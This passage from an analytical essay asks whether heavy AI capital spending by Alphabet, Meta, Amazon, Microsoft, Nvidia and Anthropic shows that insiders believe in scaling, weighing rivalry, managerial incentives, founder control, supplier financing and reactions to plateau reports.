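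Neither version is evidence that AI spending has arisen this way. Caballero called the February paper "a possibility argument", and the figures in the June version use illustrative numbers.

### A race needs a prize

Rivalry can't explain the spending unless companies have some belief in AI. A company that stays out loses business only if demand arrives, so a company certain that it won't should never build, however much it fears its competitors. With 40% of the cost recoverable, staying out would have to cost 940, more than nine times the cost of the data center, for a 5% chance of demand to justify building.

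Cloud providers can already see part of what they are competing for. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82% in a year, and growth was even faster in the following quarter. But this revenue comes from meeting demand and does not depend on models getting better.

Rivalry also explains a company's first data centers better than its last ones. In the earlier example, a second data center would be worth only 150 if demand arrived, so building it paid only if p was above 55%. If a company with only one data center would also lose 50 to rivals when demand arrived, the threshold for building the second would fall to 60/160, or 38%, which is still fairly high. The exception is a race in which the prize goes to whoever has the most computing power, because the last data center may then decide who wins.

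Alphabet's quarterly capex was $13 billion when Pichai made his remark in 2024 and $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fear of underinvesting may have justified the first figure, but it justifies the second only if Alphabet now has far more to lose by falling behind or must spend more to keep up. Otherwise, Pichai must also have become more confident of demand.

### Companies that spent less

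Apple had plenty of money but did not join in. It spent $12.72 billion on capex in fiscal 2025 (MacDailyNews, *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps*, 2025). In fiscal 2026 its operations brought in $145.1 billion (Evans, *Apple Q4 financials*, 2026), and it had $136.1 billion left after capex (MacDailyNews, *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion*, 2026). These figures imply that Apple spent only about $9 billion on capex that year.

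That is less than 2% of Apple's reported revenue of $479 billion (Apple, 2026), and less than a fifth of what Alphabet spent in a single quarter. Apple's free cash flow was more than twice that of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined over roughly the same period. Apple spent $86.4 billion buying back its shares.

Apple's choice shows that competition did not force every large technology company to build, but it does not show that Apple's executives doubt scaling. Apple mainly sells devices and does not rent out computing power, so it has less to gain from a data center and less to lose if a rival builds one. It can also use other companies' models, and announced in January 2026 that it would base its own on Google's Gemini.

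Suppose a data center would be worth 150 to Apple if demand arrived, and staying out would cost Apple nothing. Apple should build only if p is above 55%. If the data center would instead be worth 300 to Alphabet, and staying out would cost Alphabet 200, the threshold for Alphabet is 13%. Executives who put p at 40% would build at Alphabet but not at Apple.

Staying out of the AI spending race seems to have done Apple little harm so far. Evans reports that its revenue rose 15% and its iPhone sales 21% in fiscal 2026. Apple could still lose sales later if AI changes which devices people want.

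Anthropic also bought cautiously at first, out of fear of bankruptcy and not because Amodei doubted AI.

The hyperscalers started building at different times. Microsoft raised its capex by nearly half in 2023, while Amazon and Meta cut theirs and Alphabet's barely changed. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so it may have been acting on private information. The other three raised their spending sharply in 2024, after ChatGPT's success and Microsoft's larger budget had become public. They may have been copying Microsoft, afraid of losing customers to it, or responding to demand they could see for themselves.

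The order changed in 2026. At the midpoint of its guidance, Alphabet will increase its capex by about 120%, Meta by 94%, Amazon by 72% and Microsoft by 44%. Alphabet and Meta train leading models themselves, so the figures fit the idea that the best-informed companies are the most confident. But these two also spent the least of the four in 2025, and the ranking would look similar if they were trying to catch up.

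All four companies raised their plans for 2026 during the first half of the year. According to Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon's forecast rose from $200 billion to $220 billion between January and July, and Alphabet's from $175-185 billion to $195-205 billion. Meta's rose from $115-135 billion to $130-145 billion, and Microsoft's from an estimated $140 billion or more to $175 billion. Each company may have judged demand independently, or three of them may have been responding to the fourth's judgment.

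A clearer test would come if one of the companies cut its budget for its own reasons, such as a shortage of cash. Companies that were mainly racing or copying would then have less reason to keep spending, while those with their own evidence of demand would carry on and might build more to win customers the first company could no longer serve.

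## Managers' incentives and founder control

Only a few people approve a company's capital budget, and their decisions may not reflect what the rest of the company knows. They may enjoy running a larger company or overrate their own projects. Either could lead to heavy spending that outsiders mistake for well-informed confidence.

### Spare cash and the urge to grow

Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers tend to make their companies too large. Growth gives them more power, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a growing company has more senior jobs to reward subordinates with. The temptation is greatest when a company earns more cash than its good projects need. Jensen called this excess "free cash flow", a term that usually means the cash left after capex. A company that wasted all its spare cash on bad data centers would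 have no free cash flow by the usual measure, even though it had plenty by Jensen's.

Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies were soon earning far more than they could usefully invest. By the early 1980s the industry needed to shrink, but managers kept exploring. By one set of estimates, each dollar they spent found oil and gas worth from under 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about, such as a retailer and an office equipment maker. An outsider who treated the exploration budgets as a forecast of oil prices would have been misled, because managers were spending partly to avoid paying the cash out to shareholders.

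Scott Richardson, an accounting researcher, measured the problem more broadly in 2006, using nonfinancial American companies from 1988 to 2002. He subtracted the amount each company needed to maintain its existing assets from its total investment, which left its new investment. He estimated how much new investment was normal for a company with its growth prospects, size, age, debt and past spending, and counted anything above that as overinvestment. He defined spare cash as the cash from operations left over after maintenance and normal new investment.

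Companies with spare cash overinvested about 20 cents of each spare dollar on average and kept about 41 cents in cash and securities. At that rate, a company with $25 billion to spare would overinvest about $5 billion. That is substantial, but much too small to explain why four companies' capex has grown almost fivefold since 2023.

Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of overinvestment of free cash flow*, agreed that investment follows cash too closely but doubted that Richardson's method could identify why. The method is particularly weak for AI because its formula includes nothing about unreleased models. If Alphabet's executives built more data centers because an unreleased model had done well, the formula would count the extra spending as overinvestment.

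### Executives who believe too much

Managers in Jensen's theory may know that a project is bad. Malmendier and Tate (2005) studied chief executives who sincerely overrate their projects in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*. In their model, an executive who overestimates returns by 25% will accept projects that return as little as 80 cents per dollar invested, as long as the company can pay with its own cash or safe debt. If the company would have to sell shares, the executive holds back because the market price seems too low.

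Malmendier and Tate looked for overconfidence in how chief executives of 477 large American companies invested their own money between 1980 and 1994. Most had stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. A chief executive whose career and savings already depend on the company has good reason to cash in options once they are profitable. In their main test, Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly kept options past the fifth year even though the shares had risen at least 67% above the fixed price. In two other tests, they looked for executives who held an option until its final year and for those who regularly bought more of their company's shares.

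Each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 23 cents more investment under overconfident chief executives than under other chief executives. Among the fifth of companies that depended most on selling shares, the difference was about 50 cents when overconfidence was measured by whether executives held options to the final year. The difference was not statistically significant among the other four fifths.

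Malmendier and Tate saw no evidence that these executives kept their options because they had superior private information. On average, waiting earned them about 4% a year more than cashing in and buying an S&P 500 fund would have, but the results varied too widely to show that they knew more. Executives who had lost money by waiting at least once also invested about 24 cents more per dollar of cash flow. So people can stake their own wealth and their company's money on a belief without knowing more than anyone else.

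The study cannot show how much overconfident executives at very rich companies overspend. In its model, such executives invest too much regardless of cash flow if they have ample cash and credit, so comparing cash flow with investment does not measure the excess. The largest hyperscalers were in roughly this position until 2026. Their fundraising since then is a little more informative, because overconfident executives tend to prefer borrowing to selling shares. Amazon's heavy borrowing fits that pattern better than Alphabet's stock sales do.

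### Who can overrule the person in charge

Jensen thought that takeovers, or the threat of them, had forced oil companies to cut wasteful spending. But nobody can take over a company against the will of someone who holds most of its votes. Many technology founders keep a majority of the votes by holding shares that carry ten votes each and selling shares with one vote or none to the public.

| Company | Who controls most votes | Share of votes | Chief executive |
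|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% together | Sundar Pichai |
| SpaceX, which now includes xAI | Elon Musk | About 79% before it acquired xAI | Musk |
| Microsoft | Nobody | No majority holder | Satya Nadella |
| Amazon | Nobody | No majority holder | Andy Jassy |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet come from shareholder proposals to give every share one vote, which the investor network PRI published as *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

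At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, the proposal won 26.5% of the votes. *Meta AGM Results* estimates that without Zuckerberg's shares it would have won 85.2%, and that one director, John Elkann, would have received 44.6% support instead of 82.7%. These votes show that most other investors want more power over Zuckerberg, but not that they want less spending on AI. Meta's board defended the arrangement in the *Proxy Statement* (2026), saying it lets the company focus on the long term.

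That defense has some support. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites data showing that technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors may accept weak voting rights mainly from companies they already expect to do well.

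Control matters most when the person who has it owns little of the company. In the earlier break-even example, with a possible loss of 60 and a possible gain of 200, building paid if the probability of demand, p, was above 23%. Now suppose the person in control owns a share a of the company and would also get personal satisfaction worth b from a success. Building appeals to that person when

p > 60 / (260 + b/a).

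If b is 10, someone who owns the whole company would build only if p is above 22%. For an owner of 13%, about Zuckerberg's stake, the threshold is 18%. For an owner of 2%, it is 8%, because other people would bear almost all of the loss. If the satisfaction came from running a larger company, whether or not customers arrived, even the 13% owner would build at any p.

If Meta wasted $100 billion, Zuckerberg's share of the loss would be about $13 billion, so Meta's spending is fairly good evidence that he believes the spending is worthwhile. But that belief may rest on his temperament or ambition as well as on what Meta's researchers have found, and colleagues who disagree cannot outvote him. At Alphabet, two founders share control and a hired chief executive presents the budget, so a large budget probably needs agreement from more people.

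Founder control could also help explain why Meta and Alphabet are raising their capex faster than Amazon and Microsoft in 2026. But spending on this scale does not require founder control, since Amazon has no controlling shareholder and plans to spend more than Meta or Alphabet.

### Seven founders at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to give a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The share carries no claim on profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute its voting power by issuing more stock. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board.

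Lichtenberg says that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain involved for 90 days. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. The founders will probably decide how much computing power Anthropic buys, unless the directors the trust has chosen object.

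The founders' voting power is much larger than their financial stake. Together, the seven own roughly 10% of the company, or about 240 million shares each. Each has pledged to give away 80% of those shares, which would leave them with about 2% in total. In the break-even example, personal motives matter most with a stake this small, though the founders may also care how much money their charities receive.

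Anthropic's spending reflects the views of more than one unusually well-informed person. Four of its seven co-founders, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, co-wrote the 2020 OpenAI paper that described how prediction error falls with computing power. They can see Anthropic's unreleased results, but they have also built their careers on scaling, which may make them slow to accept evidence against it. Because the same people have both the best information and the strongest attachment to the idea, an outsider cannot tell how much of the spending is due to what they know and how much to that attachment.

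### Zuckerberg's bet on virtual reality

Zuckerberg had already made one large bet on a new technology. In October 2021 he renamed Facebook as Meta and said he hoped a billion people would use the "metaverse", a set of connected virtual worlds, within a decade. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, lost $6.6 billion in 2020. Its losses grew every year, reaching $19.2 billion in 2025, and totaled about $84 billion over those six years. The division accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion, according to the company's 2026 proxy statement.

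Zuckerberg very likely believed in the metaverse. He renamed the company after it, and his own share of the losses was about $11 billion. Investors objected. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, the investor who later questioned Altman about OpenAI's commitments, urged Meta to spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse. Days later, Meta reported its results and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day. Meta cut its total capex in 2023, but Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion that year.

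Some Meta employees had doubts too. The New York Times reported in 2022 that some called metaverse projects "M.M.H.", short for "make Mark happy". If many employees shared these doubts, the spending reflected Zuckerberg's beliefs rather than theirs.

Meta has since changed its plan. In January 2026 it laid off about a tenth of Reality Labs' staff, closed several virtual reality game studios and moved money toward glasses and other wearable devices. Its smart glasses sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, so the research was not all wasted. But people use the glasses to take photos and get answers to questions, which is far short of the original goal of a billion people meeting in virtual worlds.

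One failed plan cannot show how often Zuckerberg is wrong, and some of his earlier bets, such as buying Instagram, were very successful. His spending on AI is also more credible than his spending on virtual worlds. Few people wanted to spend time in Meta's virtual worlds, whereas AI companies already have large and fast-growing revenue, and several companies he does not control are making the same bet. This evidence from outside Meta matters because Reality Labs shows that his willingness to lose tens of billions of dollars is not enough on its own to make a bet credible.

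### Asking outsiders for money

The theory of spare cash fitted the hyperscalers best when they could pay for everything themselves. By late 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta needed loans, new share sales or savings to cover part of their spending. Jensen argued that companies that need outside money get more scrutiny, because investors can judge their plans each time they ask for it. He expected share prices to fall after these requests, except at companies with profitable projects they could not otherwise afford.

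Investors became harder to please in 2026. In August, Axios' *AI's bottomless pit problem* quoted Melissa Otto of S&P Global as saying that "investors are not rewarding negative free cash flow". Chittum describes the reactions to the October results.

| Company and month | Change in share price | What else investors had learned |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, August | Fell to a new low | Revenue beat expectations |
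| Alphabet, October | Down almost 13% | Profit and revenue missed expectations, and search slowed |
| Amazon, October | Down about 7% | Profit and revenue missed expectations, and the forecast for holiday profit was weak |
| Microsoft, October | Up about 4% | Profit and revenue beat expectations, and capex was lower than analysts predicted |

SpaceX is the clearest case of investors disliking the spending itself, because its revenue was better than they expected. Musk had told them that SpaceX would reach $1 trillion of revenue by 2030 or even 2029, sooner than he had forecast before. He also described plans for rockets, power and data centers, including 5 to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027. The cost seems to have worried investors more than the forecast impressed them.

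The October falls are harder to interpret, because disappointing sales would probably have hurt Alphabet's and Amazon's shares whatever the companies spent. Axios noted in August that strong cloud results and large backlogs had recently lifted the shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google despite their heavy spending. Investors apparently accept high capex more readily when they can see customers paying for it. Their reaction therefore reflects their view of demand and returns, and is weak evidence of whether they expect models to improve.

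A falling share price may not restrain a founder who holds most of the votes. Investors in Meta or SpaceX can sell their shares, but they cannot replace Zuckerberg or Musk. They gain real influence only when the company needs their money, since they can then refuse to buy new shares or demand a lower price. Anthropic's listing would test this, because the buyers would provide tens of billions of dollars but have almost no say in how the company spends the money.

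Lenders scrutinize AI spending differently. An Alphabet bondholder gets the same interest whether AI transforms the economy or merely does well, and mostly needs to know that Alphabet will survive, which its search advertising business may be enough to show. A lender to a smaller company that depends entirely on AI has to think much harder about whether there will be enough customers, so that lender's willingness to lend is better evidence of demand.

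If lenders and new shareholders keep financing the spending, it has passed a second check, but these investors usually know less about AI than the executives asking for the money.

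## Chip makers and cloud providers as interested parties

Some of the money for AI now comes from the companies that sell the equipment or rent it out. Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft know far more about AI than an ordinary bondholder does, and all four have invested in AI labs. They also earn more when labs buy more computing power, which makes both their statements and their investments harder to interpret.

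### Nvidia's three scaling laws

In November 2024 an analyst asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whether the scaling of language models had stalled. Huang replied that scaling still worked in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Computer Weekly quotes him as conceding that this was "an empirical law, not a fundamental physical law". He added that pretraining was no longer enough by itself, and that developers had also found ways to scale post-training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from feedback, and the amount of computing the finished model does before it answers.

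Huang presented these as three scaling laws at the CES trade show in January 2025. That November, Nvidia told investors in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that all three "remain intact".

The evidence for scaling laws is strongest in pretraining, where researchers have measured how prediction error falls over a huge range of computing power. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model solved more math problems as it got more computing power in post-training or more time to think. Each equal gain again required multiplying the computing power. "Law" is a loose term for these two patterns, because the gains vary a lot between tasks and no single formula describes them.

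Computing for longer can help by giving a model more attempts at a problem. For example, if a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The extra attempts are useful only if something can recognize the right answer, such as a program that checks proofs. They don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

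By August 2026 Huang was talking less about whether models would improve and more about money. "Now, compute is revenue," he said in Nvidia's results that month (Nvidia, 2026). In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he estimated that an AI agent, which plans and carries out a task in many steps, needs 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a person using AI directly.

On the same call, Nvidia said that generating text on its new Vera Rubin systems costs one thirty-fifth as much as on the previous generation. If both figures applied to the same task, giving it to an agent would cost 0.4 to 2.9 times as much as the task did before. Agents may still increase total spending on chips, but mainly because people give them far more work.

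### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Its data center business brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%. The company's gross margin is about 75%.

Nvidia depends on a small number of buyers. Hyperscalers accounted for 55% of its data center revenue in the quarter to July, according to its quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026). Three direct customers provided 44% of all revenue in the first half of the fiscal year. These three may not be hyperscalers, because Nvidia also sells to manufacturers that build servers for other companies.

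Huang's claims could still be true, and the research on prediction error is equally good evidence whether a chip maker or a critic cites it. But Nvidia would probably say that scaling was working even if it had doubts. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that scaling will continue, and that Nvidia is certain to predict this if it is true and 95% likely to predict it if it is false. Nvidia's prediction should then raise the observer's estimate from 50% to about 51%.

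Nvidia's demand forecasts are more informative, because the company sees orders from almost every large buyer and investors can soon check its forecasts against results. In August it predicted that the five largest hyperscalers would spend $1.3 trillion on capex in 2027. The market had expected about $1.0 trillion or less, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*. Nvidia also forecast that its own revenue would grow about 70% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, and has since raised that forecast. Huang said the company had never before forecast revenue a full year ahead.

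### When suppliers risk their own money

Nvidia has to order memory and manufacturing capacity long before its customers pay. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that these supply commitments reached $390 billion in autumn 2026, up from $279 billion in the summer. The summer total was mainly for long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026) in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*.

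The products Nvidia sold in its latest quarter cost it about $29 billion to supply. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of supply, or about two years if its costs grew by 70%. Nvidia will lose a lot of money if demand collapses soon, unless it can resell the memory or renegotiate. It took a smaller loss of this kind in 2022, when it recorded a charge of about $1.3 billion in one quarter, mostly for stock and supply orders that it no longer expected to need.

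The commitments are therefore much better evidence than Huang's speeches that Nvidia expects demand to last. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchases also keep rivals from getting enough manufacturing capacity, and a company may order more than it expects to need if that weakens its competitors. The same report says Huang had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable before he resigned in November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him on November 23.

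Nvidia's orders also lead its suppliers to invest. Nvidia says its new agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics support extra capacity for substrates, the bases on which manufacturers mount chips. If the two suppliers expand because Nvidia has promised to buy from them, their spending mostly reflects Nvidia's forecast and their trust in it.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and many of its competitors, has good reason to distrust customers' optimistic forecasts. A customer that asks for too much future capacity may lose little, but TSMC would be left with an idle factory. The New York Times reported in 2024 that TSMC executives had found Sam Altman's ideas for dozens of new chip factories absurd.

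The table compares TSMC's capex with that of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, in billions of dollars. TSMC's 2026 figure is its forecast from January 2026.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 36 | 30 | 30 | 41 | 52-56 |
| The four companies | about 150 | about 150 | about 245 | about 410 | 720-740 |

TSMC's spending rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while the four companies' spending nearly tripled. When TSMC announced its forecast for 2026, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was very nervous about whether AI demand was real. He said he had spent months asking cloud providers how AI was helping their businesses, and had checked that they could pay.

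TSMC's slower growth in capital spending does not show that it doubted AI. AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of its revenue in 2025, so it could have expanded AI production much faster than its total budget grew. It also has few serious competitors in making the most advanced chips, so it loses fewer customers by building slowly than Amazon would.

A cautious company's decision to spend more is still good evidence that it expects several years of demand, though not fully independent evidence, because Wei relied partly on what the cloud providers told him. His questions were about customers' profits and finances, so the answers bear more on demand and returns than on whether models will improve.

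### How Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI was meant to work

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In return, OpenAI planned to use at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to Futurum Research's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* (2025). Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI installed the equipment, at about $10 billion per gigawatt.

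Nvidia says it can sell about $40 billion of Vera Rubin equipment per gigawatt. For each one, the money would have moved roughly like this:

1. Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI shares.
2. OpenAI adds $30 billion from its customers, lenders and other investors.
3. OpenAI, or a cloud company that rents capacity to it, buys $40 billion of equipment from Nvidia.
4. Nvidia pays about $10 billion to have the equipment made.

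Nvidia ends up with the shares and $20 billion more cash than it started with. It would profit even if the shares were certain to become worthless. In that case, the investment would amount to a 25% discount for a large customer, and would be almost no evidence of whether Nvidia believed in OpenAI.

This reasoning depends on whether Nvidia could have sold the same equipment to someone else. If it could, the investment would bring in no extra sales, and Nvidia would be risking $10 billion on OpenAI's future. Nvidia says demand exceeds what it can supply, which would make its investments in labs more like bets on the labs' success.

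By contrast, *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's systems had become too expensive even for major cloud providers, while Nvidia faced an "avalanche" of wafers and memory. Huang reportedly responded by financing smaller cloud companies that would buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's inventory grew by almost half between January and July, to $31.6 billion. Nvidia attributed the growth to the coming launch of Vera Rubin, which is plausible given the $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales in the next quarter.

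The two companies never turned the $100 billion plan into a final agreement. Nvidia instead agreed in February 2026 to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round, and Huang said soon afterward that the full $100 billion was unlikely. Yet by August OpenAI's existing and planned commitments had grown by a fifth, to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, so the smaller investment was a poor guide to demand.

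Nvidia then guaranteed some of the lease and power payments for OpenAI's Ohio campus, up to $105 billion. The guarantees take effect in stages as the builder completes the site, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways, and the guarantees end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the site will use Nvidia's AI systems almost exclusively.

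The first 4.25 gigawatts could bring Nvidia about $170 billion in sales, at $40 billion per gigawatt. At the profit margins Nvidia forecasts for next year, about $123 billion would remain after the cost of the equipment, which is more than the maximum it could owe under the guarantees. Later upgrades would bring in more. The danger for Nvidia is that OpenAI defaults after the builder has finished the site but before anyone has bought the equipment. A guarantee on these terms suggests Nvidia thinks this is unlikely, but even a supplier with serious doubts about OpenAI could have reason to offer one.

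Nvidia similarly supports smaller cloud companies by promising to pay for part of a data center's capacity if other customers do not use it. Lenders rely on that promise when they finance the project, and the cloud company spends much of the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had made $29 billion of cloud commitments by late July, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*. These cloud companies' chip orders are therefore not fully independent evidence of demand, because they rest partly on Nvidia's own promise.

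### Cloud providers that own part of their customers

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. These arrangements increasingly overlap. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, a deal that Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* calls a "compute pact". Azure would run that capacity on Nvidia's chips, so the purchase would bring revenue to both investors, whose combined investment of up to $15 billion could cover half of it.

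The next table shows a simpler, made-up case in which a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab promises to spend all of it on the provider's servers.

| Where the money appears | Amount | How an observer might read it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's investment | $10 billion | The provider believes in the lab |
| The lab's purchase commitment | $10 billion | The lab expects to need more computing power |
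| The provider's backlog | $10 billion | Customers want the provider's capacity |

These figures represent only $10 billion, all of it from the two companies, but news reports could add them up to $30 billion of confidence in AI. If the provider then spends $6 billion on servers to fill the order, that money appears again as the provider's capital spending and as a chip maker's revenue.

A rise in the lab's valuation can look like another sign of success. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the first half of its fiscal year, 17% of its pre-tax profit. Those gains depend on what investors think the companies are worth, so they are not evidence of demand for chips.

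A cloud provider's stake in an AI lab can still be some evidence of what the provider believes about scaling. A provider that works closely with a lab may see results that ordinary investors do not, and it could sell the lab computing power without buying shares. The investment is better evidence if the lab is free to spend the money elsewhere, or if the provider buys more shares than it needs to win the contract.

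Circular funding can also become less important over time. By late 2025, Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for that year alone exceeded both that sum and OpenAI's total revenue. So Microsoft was no longer just getting its own money back, but OpenAI still needed other investors to help pay the bill. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue has likewise made its suppliers' investments a smaller share of the money it has to spend.

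### The case for supplier financing

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, answered the criticism in August. "We know some will call this circular financing," she told investors. She said labs have plenty of customers but are growing faster than their credit. A lender to a data center usually wants a long contract with a financially strong tenant, and a lab only a few years old cannot offer that. Nvidia can guarantee the rent and, if the lab fails, help move the chips to another customer.

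The argument has some merit. The rise in rental prices for AI chips in early 2026 suggests that the shortage was real, and a supplier that understands the equipment may be better able than a bank to judge the risk. Kress expected about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year to come from labs it supports financially, so about three quarters would not depend on that support.

Kress was less convincing about how little Nvidia was risking. She said its investments of nearly $50 billion in leading labs were a small fraction of its expected free cash flow over the same period, but she didn't say how long that period was. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares of all kinds in the first half of its fiscal year, equal to about 61% of its free cash flow. Moving the chips to another customer could work if a single lab failed, but if customers lost interest in AI generally, Nvidia would have to pay on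 its guarantees while its own sales were falling.

Nvidia has also arranged for six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to set up financing platforms intended to raise over $500 billion from outside investors. The terms will determine how much of that money is independent evidence of demand. Investors who lend to a lab on its own credit have to judge whether it will find enough customers, but if Nvidia guarantees the loan, they mainly have to judge whether Nvidia could cover the debt.

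## What companies did with their spending plans after reports of a plateau

If capital spending reveals what insiders believe about scaling, it should change when they get bad news about it. Since late 2024 there have been several plateau reports, which are news reports or disappointing releases that people took as evidence that scaling had stopped producing worthwhile gains. After these reports, no hyperscaler in the table below lowered its capex guidance for the current year at the next opportunity. Microsoft forecast slower capex growth for the following year, but that forecast was wrong.

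The table places each episode between the nearest guidance on either side.

| Episode | Last guidance before | Next guidance after | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: new models disappoint OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Microsoft, October 30: quarterly capex to rise from $20.0 billion | Microsoft, January 29, 2025: about $22.6 billion in each of the next two quarters, then slower growth | Signed contracts and other signs of demand |
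| January 27, 2025: share prices fall over DeepSeek's R1 | Meta, January 24: $60-65 billion for 2025 | Meta, January 29: unchanged | AI projects and the core business |
| February 2025: analysts say Microsoft has dropped leases | Microsoft, January 29: as above | Microsoft, April 30: unchanged | Demand still above capacity |
| August 7, 2025: GPT-5 disappoints many users | Alphabet, July 23: $85 billion for 2025 | Alphabet, October 29: $91-93 billion | Demand from cloud customers |
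| November 2026: AI does less well on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on tests | Four companies, late October: $720-740 billion for 2026 | Expected in January 2027 | None yet |

### The disappointing models of late 2024

Bloomberg published the most detailed plateau report on November 13, 2024, and NDTV republished it in full as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. People familiar with OpenAI's next large model, Orion, said it had missed the company's targets and was a smaller step forward than GPT-4. An upcoming version of Google's Gemini also fell short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous version, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size and cost. The labs were running short of good new training data.

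Because the bad news came from inside the labs, comparing Microsoft's spending guidance before and after the news report would be a good test of what insiders believe, provided Microsoft didn't already know. But Orion's weakness at coding had been apparent since late summer, so Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, may well have known about it before giving its guidance on October 30. If so, that guidance already reflected the bad news, and comparing it with the next guidance mainly shows how Microsoft responded to outsiders finding out.

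On the October call, an analyst asked Satya Nadella what would limit Microsoft's spending on future models that might cost tens of billions of dollars. According to Microsoft's transcript, he said training spending would be "very limited by your monetization of inference in a given generation". On this account, a disappointing model reduces spending only after it has led to weak sales, which could take a year or more.

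Alphabet raised its capital budget despite a disappointing model of its own. In December 2024 Sundar Pichai said at a New York Times event that the easy gains were over and that progress would get harder in 2025. Two months later Alphabet announced plans for about $75 billion in capital spending in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024.

Insiders could know that one model had fallen short and still expect AI to improve, because they had just found another way to use computing power. In September 2024, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model that works longer on each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster at about the time such reasoning models appeared, although the speedup may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics. A company that saw both the shortfall and the progress of reasoning models had little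 reason to cut its total budget, even if it lost faith in simply training larger models.

### Cheaper AI from DeepSeek

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model roughly as good as o1, on January 20, 2025, and appeared to have built it for far less money. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Investors were still nervous when Microsoft reported its results, and its shares fell 4.2% the next morning (Bakst, 2025, *Microsoft’s AI grew 157% year over year, but it’s not fast enough*).

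R1 was evidence against a plateau because it showed that developers could get more out of each chip. Investors feared that companies would therefore need fewer chips, but Nadella took the opposite view. According to the trading platform Moomoo, he acknowledged on the results call that DeepSeek had made real innovations and argued that lower prices would lead people to use AI more.

Meta's guidance is the clearest comparison, because Zuckerberg announced a budget of $60-65 billion three days before share prices fell and Meta repeated the figure two days after. But five days is too short for a company to rethink a budget of that size. In April Meta raised the range to $64-72 billion. It attributed the increase to additional data centers and higher hardware prices, so some of the extra money would not buy more computing power.

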